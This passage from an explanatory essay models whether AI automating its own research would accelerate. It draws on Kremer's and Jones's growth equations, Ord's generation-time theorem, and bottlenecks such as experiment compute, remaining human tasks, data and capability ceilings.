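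| 1960s | 2.0% |

The early figures are rough because they come from archaeology and anthropology, but nobody doubts that growth was extremely slow. Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the seas and almost cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Places with more land could support more people, so they should have made faster progress. By 1500, the five places ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Tasmania lacked even the boomerangs and stone-headed tools of mainland Australia, and everyone on Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 120. However, five places are a small sample, and they differed in more than size.

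Ideas could have been getting harder to find throughout this period. Kremer generalises the model with Jones's equation and uses modern growth rates and the historical pattern to estimate λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6. With these values, doubling the level of technology makes the next percentage gain about 1.5 times as hard. But it also supports eight times as many people, who would make about 12 times as much progress if ideas were no harder to find. Growth therefore becomes about eight times as fast. So growth can accelerate without ideas getting easier to find, as long as each advance brings in enough new researchers.

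In 1960, three engineers extended the trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2026, population growth had been falling for decades. Kremer attributes this to a limit on how fast population can grow. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose instead of falling back. At first, higher incomes meant more surviving children. Later, as parents' time became more valuable and they invested more in education, people chose to have fewer.

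In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) dates this change to around 1880. After that, more output no longer led to more people, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Since about 1900, income per person in the most advanced countries has risen by roughly 2% a year. The number of researchers has kept growing because countries put more of their people and money into research, but the additional researchers have only offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

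The doubling times of world output show the same change. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and output has grown more slowly since then.

Kremer's history counts against the claim that self-improvement always slows to a stop. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* goes further, treating acceleration as the normal pattern and the past 50 years as an aberration. That gives too little weight to why the acceleration ended. It depended on better technology leading to more people, and it stopped when technology no longer had that effect. If AI could do research in people's place, better technology could again lead to more researchers, without the two decades a person takes to grow up.

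### Growth modes and the fixed human brain

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated how much this history can reveal about AI. They also disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would benefit one project or many.

Hanson sees long-run growth as a series of jumps from one steady rate to another. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years and finds three such "growth modes": hunting, farming and industry. Output rose by a factor of a few hundred during each, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson tentatively concludes that another mode could begin within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years. A later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, is a little more conservative and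 predicts a transition that takes less than five years and leads to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

Three modes provide only two transitions to learn from, and Hanson admits that the data on early periods are poor. The data also fit Kremer's smooth acceleration fairly well. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a researcher who had built an elaborate statistical model of this history wrote that the data were so bad that the mathematics might add little to an informal debate. Extending a series of jumps also doesn't explain what causes them, whereas Kremer's model at least has a mechanism and accounts for the slowdown.

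Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that earlier technologies offer little direct evidence about the returns from reinvesting intelligence, because people with the same kind of brain developed all of them. Writing, science and computers gave people better tools for thinking but did not change the design of the brain. A chip designer in 2014 had far better tools than one in 1971, but the same kind of brain. If the designers had run on the chips they designed, each faster chip would also have made them faster.

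Machine tools, compilers and the work of Engelbart's group all made people more productive, but the inventive thought still came from human brains, and better tools did not produce more of those. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must follow the same path once it can do all of the research.

Hanson is right, though, that growth sped up without a comparable change in the brain. He estimates that growth was about ten thousand times faster in the industrial mode than in the hunting mode. The increase in the number of people may explain this, as in Kremer's model. Growth was therefore limited by the total supply of research labour, which depends on the number of researchers as well as on their speed and ability.

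We could remove the limit of the human brain and still not know how hard the remaining problems are. Kremer's population loop accelerated because each doubling of technology multiplied research output by about 12, while research became 1.5 times as difficult. Both numbers could be very different for AI.

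## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

If AI took over all of its own research, whether its progress sped up would depend on the same comparison as in Kremer's population loop. Each doubling of AI's efficiency doubles the number of copies that can run on the same chips. The larger workforce finishes the next doubling sooner if it takes less than twice as much research as the last one, but progress slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

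Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates how self-improvement can speed up in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a toy model that measures research progress in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Forethought calls this a *software intelligence explosion*, an acceleration that better software can sustain on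 a fixed stock of chips.

If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the workforce only doubles each time.

### The threshold

Jones's equation turns this into a general rule. With L as the amount of research labour, it reads

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance, and let C be the stock of chips. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of copies that the chips can run:

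L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k, so

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = k × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, the growth rate falls. Full automation raises the exponent on A from 1 − β, its value with a fixed human workforce, to 1 − β + λ.

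The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate, r equals λ/β, so the condition for acceleration is that r is above 1. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is, but their values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.5 but lowers p to 1.1, so growth accelerates more gently. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here.

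The model accounts for AI becoming more efficient, but not for it becoming smarter. Ord therefore describes it as a model of a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also use its research effort to raise its intelligence. Forethought tries to include better abilities by counting an improvement as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling its efficiency would. With this definition, r covers more of what matters but is much harder to measure.

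### Three curves from the same starting point

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If q stands for that factor, the first n doublings take

6 × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = 6 × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months

Ten doublings make AI 1,024 times as efficient. When p is 1, every doubling takes six months, so all ten take 60 months. For other values of p, the first doubling still takes six months, but each later one takes q times as long as the one before. When p is 1.2, q is about 0.871 and q¹⁰ is 0.25, so the ten doublings take 6 × 0.75 / 0.129, or about 35 months. When p is 0.8, q is about 1.149 and q¹⁰ is 4, so they take about 121 months.

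| | p = 1.2 | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Total gain after one year | 4.5-fold | 4-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Total gain after two years | 38-fold | 16-fold | 10-fold |
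| Total gain after three years | 1,800-fold | 64-fold | 24-fold |

After a year the three curves are still close together and would be hard to tell apart with today's rough measures of AI progress. Two years later, the fastest is 75 times as high as the slowest. The next 1,024-fold gain would take less than nine months on the fastest curve and about 40 years on the slowest.

A loop below the threshold can still be very fast at first. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five together raise efficiency about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A developer in either case would make startling progress in the first few months.

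The curves also assume that nobody adds any chips. If the stock of chips keeps growing at a steady rate, a loop with r below 1 doesn't fade away. It settles at the point where the extra chips just make up for the rising difficulty, which Jones's equation puts at

growth rate of efficiency = growth rate of chips × r / (1 − r)

If chips double every year, efficiency would end up doubling four times a year with r at 0.8 and once a year with r at 0.5. Either way, growth is fast and exponential, but it depends on the chip supply and stops accelerating once it reaches that rate.

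### Bostrom's ratio

Many discussions of the intelligence explosion use a verbal version of this argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort going into making a system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to make smarter. Jones's growth rate resembles optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, with δ × L^λ as the numerator and A^β as the denominator. When AI provides the labour, the numerator grows as A^λ, so it grows faster than the denominator only if λ is larger than β.

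However, Bostrom's ratio gives the absolute rate of change, while Jones's fraction gives the percentage rate. If recalcitrance stays constant and optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. This difference can cause confusion about whether progress is getting harder. If β is 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips, each *percentage* gain needs more effort than the last, so ideas are getting harder to find in Jones's sense. But each *absolute* gain needs less effort, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense is falling.

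Bostrom's terms are also vague. *What is optimization power, formally?* argues that his definition of optimisation power is circular because it relies only on the rate of change and recalcitrance. If a system improves quickly, one can always say that optimisation power was high or recalcitrance low. In Jones's version, researchers can at least try to measure labour and efficiency separately and then estimate λ and β.

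*Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. Some reasons to expect low recalcitrance depend on one-off gains, such as existing hardware that better software could suddenly put to use, and AI developers have probably used these up already. The argument therefore has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. For that increase to meet the threshold, labour has to grow fast enough, after allowing for duplicated work, to outpace the rise in difficulty.

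### Researchers that run on the chips they improve

Computer scientists worked out most of this mathematics decades before economists applied Jones's equation to AI. Their loop ran through better chips rather than better software, but it has the same form. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and that twice as many would halve the doubling time. Machines as capable as people could then join the workforce, and better chips would make more of them affordable. In symbols:

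dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and a is (ln 2)/4, which gives the four-year doubling time when c is 1.

For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If R is 1, which means spending enough to add the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the timing depends mostly on the falling cost of computing.

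Ord gives a simpler version, in which AI takes over the research behind Moore's law and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those chips, so they then work twice as fast and need one year for the second doubling. The third takes half a year, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years.

Solomonoff and Ord both leave out the rising difficulty of chip research in these examples, although Ord lists it as an obstacle. If the difficulty rose only as fast as it has in the past, including it would make little difference. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four. But this calculation makes two doubtful assumptions, that a gain in transistors per chip is an equal gain in research speed and that the time and money needed to build factories can be ignored.

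Solomonoff also suspected that λ could be higher for machines than for people. Language limits how much human scientists can tell each other, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. Making the machine n times as large might therefore make it much more than n times as productive. But many copies of the same AI might all have the same idea, which would lower λ.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how much feedback the explosion needs. He began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If only people add knowledge, at a steady pace, the result is Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, computer speed follows Moore's law closely for a long time, because people still do nearly all the work, and then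 shoots up to infinity. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore does not rule out that feedback from computers is about to take over.

Moravec thought this first assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Growth was exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but still explosive if it rose with the square of knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) then solved the equation for any exponent. In the notation used here, if A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, it reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) years, which is one year when p is 2, ten years when p is 1.1, and a century when p is 1.01. When p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

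In a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, which β measures, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people, which λ measures. Neither effect rules out an explosion by itself, and their strength would have to be measured to tell whether they prevent one.

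### Accelerating without reaching infinity

The curve with p at 1.2 reaches infinity after about 46 months, because its doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum. This is a *finite-time singularity*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite, and a model can describe progress well until shortly before it breaks down. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, makes the same point about theories of gravity, which contain singularities but are still useful elsewhere. He adds that economists have often chosen equations for the growth of knowledge because they rule out explosive growth. Such models therefore can't serve as evidence against it. Sandberg also sees the opposite bias, since people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to look for data that fit one.

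Ord asks whether acceleration has to lead to a singularity at all. Suppose progress depends on current capability in some general way, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A), so the time needed to pass through every level is

total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this sum is finite, there is a singularity. When f(A) is A^p, the sum is finite for every p above 1, so any accelerating loop of that kind has a singularity. When f(A) is A × log A, growth still accelerates, but the sum is infinite, so there is no singularity.

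In this second case, log A grows exponentially. If log A doubles every year, a system that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. A eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

This kind of growth could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, so that output per researcher rises with the logarithm of A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil prefers this form in the *SingularityisNear Appendix* because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But in equations where progress is continuous, this growth falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and a small change in the difficulty of research would move it out of that range.

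### Generation time

Real AI development happens in steps, because somebody, or some AI, has to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. People barely notice steps this short, but a generation of AI can take months.

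With a fixed generation time, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each makes only a finite improvement. The difference this makes to the curve with p at 1.2 is large. Suppose each generation takes six months and improves A by A^1.2, so that the first one doubles it, as before. A then rises like this:

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
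|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 26 | 76 | 256 | 1,033 | 5,170 |

The continuous version becomes infinite after 46 months, and the stepwise version has improved about 5,000-fold after 48. The stepwise version is still accelerating, since its first generation was twice as good as the one before it and its eighth is five times as good as the seventh. A developer exactly one generation behind would therefore fall further behind in relative terms, even without a singularity.

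To get a singularity from a loop that moves in steps, the generation time itself has to shrink towards zero, and it has to do so quickly enough. If it goes from 12 months to 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If it goes from 12 months to 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), it also approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit. The third and fourth terms together are more than half of the first, and so are the fifth to eighth, and so are the ninth to sixteenth. Ord's theorem states that a singularity occurs if and only if

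1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. the improvements add up to an infinite total.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other. In Ord's examples, there is no singularity if the nth generation takes time 1/n, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. There is one if the nth generation takes time 1/n^1.01, even if it adds only 1/n to A. In the example of the chips that run their own researchers, generation times halve, which satisfies the first condition, and speed doubles with each generation, which more than satisfies the second.

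Generation time and doubling time are easy to confuse. A loop that doubles A in one month has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. If each generation brings a larger jump than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. A falling doubling time is a sign of acceleration, but it doesn't show that generations are getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring leading AI laboratories to report their generation times for this reason.

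Some improvements shorten the loop. Forethought describes a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. A developer could use all of it to train a more powerful system in the same time, or could train in a third of the time and still put a tenfold gain into the new system. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could keep shortening the loop all the way to zero. If the loop settles at a minimum length and each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes exponential again, though possibly much faster than people could achieve.

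Ord's argument makes a literal singularity unlikely, but a leader could still run away from its rivals without one if the growth rate rose for long enough. That would happen if r stayed above 1 over a wide range of efficiency. Even a one-off speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

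His result does limit what anyone can learn from early data, because a singularity depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability. Measurements over a short range can neither confirm nor exclude one. Even Ord's example of monthly growth that climbs from 10% to 20% to 30% would never reach infinity if the pattern continued forever. An estimate of r above 1 today is evidence that a fully automated loop would accelerate at first, but weaker evidence about how long the acceleration would last.

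### How the choice of measure changes the curve

The shape of the curve also depends on what A measures, as with chess programs' Elo ratings. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this dependence among the arguments that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning odds of ten to one, ignoring draws. If a program gains 100 points a year, the percentage growth of its rating falls slightly each year, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a steady 78%. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about the program makes one better than the other. Choosing a scale is even harder for intelligence in general, because researchers don't agree on what to measure.

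The threshold stays the same under some changes in how we measure efficiency. Suppose we use B, the square root of A. B's percentage growth rate is half of A's, so the two rates rise and fall together, and the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. The exponent p does change, from 1.2 to 1.4 in the example above. Taking the logarithm can remove the acceleration altogether. If A grows as in the example where the number of zeros doubles every year, log A grows at a constant percentage rate.

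If A rises above every finite number before some date, so does log A. Ord therefore concludes that the test for a singularity is the same on a wide range of measures. The exceptions are measures with a ceiling. Suppose a system goes from one mistake in every 100 tasks to one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, and at some date stops making mistakes. The average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite on that date, while the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and finally to 100%. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that AI can complete, which behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. An infinite result would mean that the AI was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. The AI could still be worse than a person at other things, such as learning from a few examples.

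The choice of scale changes the size of a capability lead, but it doesn't affect anything measured in calendar time, such as the generation time or a developer's time lead. A chess program rated 3,000 is 7% ahead of one rated 2,800 in Elo points, and about three times as strong in odds. If both gain 100 points a year, the percentage lead slowly shrinks and the odds ratio stays the same.

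## What could slow or stop the acceleration

Jones's equation has one input, research labour, which a fully automated loop supplies for itself. Real AI research also uses chips for experiments and data for training, and people still do part of the work. None of these becomes more plentiful just because AI gets more efficient, so a shortage of any of them could keep the growth rate from rising even if r is above 1.

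### Chips for experiments

A laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have to test all their ideas on the same chips as before. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The usual reply is that extra labour lets the laboratory learn more from each experiment. AI researchers could think longer about which experiments to run, design them more carefully, or try ideas on small models and extrapolate.

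Much depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips. If the elasticity is 2, laboratories use about 20% more chips per researcher. If it is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, because chips can't do much of what the researchers did. Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

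Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in Jones's equation with a measure of research effort that combines the two inputs:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, σ (sigma) is the elasticity and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. If the weights are equal and K stays fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

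| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no limit |

When σ is above 1, lasting acceleration requires λ to exceed β. When σ is exactly 1, it requires λ × (1 − γ) to exceed β, which is harder. When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a maximum, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative. In that case even a fixed team of people would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. But if σ is only slightly below 1, the maximum might not matter for a long time. At 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour still leaves research effort far below it.

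To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If chips and researchers were complements, the laboratories should have spent a growing share of their money on people, since cheap chips would be of little use without them. Instead, the share spent on wages fell, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

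A second estimate replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments that can be run close to the scale of the best models. Such an experiment needs more computing power as those models grow, and its price rose faster than wages. Laboratories still shifted their spending towards computing, as they would if researchers couldn't do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

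Better algorithms wouldn't relieve a shortage of chips for experiments. They make the experiments and the frontier models more efficient by the same factor, so the same chips still allow the same number of near-frontier experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that gain comes only once. For the number of experiments to keep growing on the same chips, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models.

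Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two answers. The first is based on better data, but if its model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result. The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently, and to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onward.

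The data on experiments are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments, but they are so far apart that I would put little weight on either value of σ.

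*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

Training itself may need more chips too. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version of this, capability is

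C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer has more chips.

A developer could use better AI to earn the money for those chips, which might accelerate progress. Progress would then depend on how quickly factories, power supplies and data centres could be built. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

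### Tasks that still need people

The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do all but 10 days of that work. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days. If AI is a hundred times as fast, it takes just under 11. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 days of human work, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast as before. In general, the maximum speedup is 1 divided by the share of the original work that people still do. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which originally described how much extra processors can speed up a program.

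But the human share may shrink as the technology improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, and a 1% improvement in the technology cuts the share that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement reduces a human share of 10% to 1%, which raises the cap from tenfold to a hundredfold.

Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how fast the share would have to shrink. In the strictest case, every project needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does its part instantly. Research effort then rises as A^μ, and

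growth rate = constant × A^(λμ − β)

Growth accelerates if λμ is larger than β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, as it is for chips, each doubling of efficiency would have to remove at least 13% of the remaining human work for growth to accelerate. If β is 3, which is close to its value for the whole US economy, each doubling would have to remove about 88%.

A few tasks that are hard to automate don't rule out an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reaches the same conclusion from indirect evidence. But developers will probably automate the easy tasks first. The last few per cent may be tasks such as choosing which problem to work on, and progress on the rest of the research may do little to make those easier to automate.

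### Growth spurts

Even without any human tasks, AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of a system than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a system that needs two algorithms. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. AI can improve only the second.

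Suppose a system runs two algorithms that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling the second algorithm's efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 75, which makes AI better at finding the next improvement. Once the second algorithm is ten times as efficient as at the start, it uses only 5 of the remaining 55 units, so doubling its efficiency again saves just 2.5. Even if it used no computing at all, the whole system would be only twice as efficient as when it started. The result is a *growth spurt*, which fades unless AI learns to improve the first algorithm as well.

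A spurt can also end because the algorithm AI is improving has little room left to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip are already 50% efficient, AI can at most double their efficiency. Some other parts of AI development have had far more room. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026.

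Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results with little computing power, as when it makes a finished model run faster. Testing a new architecture, the basic design of a network, takes much more. The developers of ZGCM-1 rated architecture design well below running experiments, which fits this expectation. For a while, a temporary growth spurt would look like the start of a lasting acceleration. Developers could help distinguish the two by publishing which algorithms AI is improving and how much each contributes to the total cost.

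### Data and the complexity brake

Data may be among the harder parts for AI to improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most algorithmic progress has come from better data, in which case finding better algorithms won't be enough. They also cite the view that most of it has worked like adding more data, which would make a shortage less serious. Filtering out poor text seems to bring a one-time gain, but AI could help create practice tasks for the later stages of training. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

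Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a more general objection, which they called the complexity brake, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review*. In the passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the more deeply scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined every structure in the brain separately, so neuroscientists find the brain harder to understand as they learn more about it.

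Extracts in *Existential risk from AI* show that Allen and Greaves thought software able to start an intelligence explosion would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Later AI development has weakened this part of their argument. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists two other routes from their essay, duplicating a brain and creating an equivalent from scratch. Developers have taken an approach closer to the second, training large networks on data without first working out how people think.

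Progress could still slow if each improvement made the AI systems themselves more complicated and harder to improve again. In Jones's equation, β would then rise with A instead of staying constant, and a loop that began above the threshold could later fall below it. But advances can also reduce complexity. One of Kling's readers objected that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

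The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the complexity brake to language models in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects it to disrupt society within a few years, but he thinks each round of self-improvement loses too much to friction for progress to take off.

Progress is slowed partly because AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. According to Lambert, over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the search for better models, attracted immense hype during Lambert's doctorate but never changed the researcher's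 job.

Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and that few could come up with tasks for 300 or 400 every day. Agents running on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. People still decide who gets the chips, so a company is unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth of them for experiments that it alone controls.

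The equations already allow for most of this. Duplicated ideas lower λ, and a person who has to assign the tasks counts as part of the human share. Both make acceleration less likely without ruling it out. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude leads much more of the company's research than it did when Lambert wrote. Lambert's forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is hard to test without a stated measure because the shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings.

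### Ceilings and the four phases

Any real explosion would also run into a ceiling at some point. Ord lists six possible kinds:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unfair game and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
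- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program on the same chips.
- **Training data.** The available data may leave out much of what a system needs to learn, especially things that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** Its own limitations could stall the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

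Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop far short of producing a perfectly rational mind, and that separate explosions might stop at different levels.

With a ceiling, the path as a whole becomes an S-curve, but growth can still accelerate over most of the climb. In the ordinary logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning. Adding a ceiling M to the loop with p at 1.2 gives a different result:

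growth rate = k × A^0.2 × (1 − A/M)

The effect of a ceiling on acceleration depends on how far away it is. While A is far below M, the part in brackets stays close to 1 and the growth rate rises with A, peaking when A reaches one-sixth of M. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the growth rate keeps rising through a 167,000-fold improvement, or more than 17 doublings, and peaks at over nine times its original value. It doesn't drop below that original value until A is about 94% of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is only ten times the starting level, the growth rate barely rises and peaks before the first doubling.

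The growth rate might reach a limit long before capability does. Ord thinks this is likely because the time between generations can't shrink forever. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and an agent can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out if nothing else changes.

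If each generation brings the same percentage improvement, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation, so growth accelerates.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

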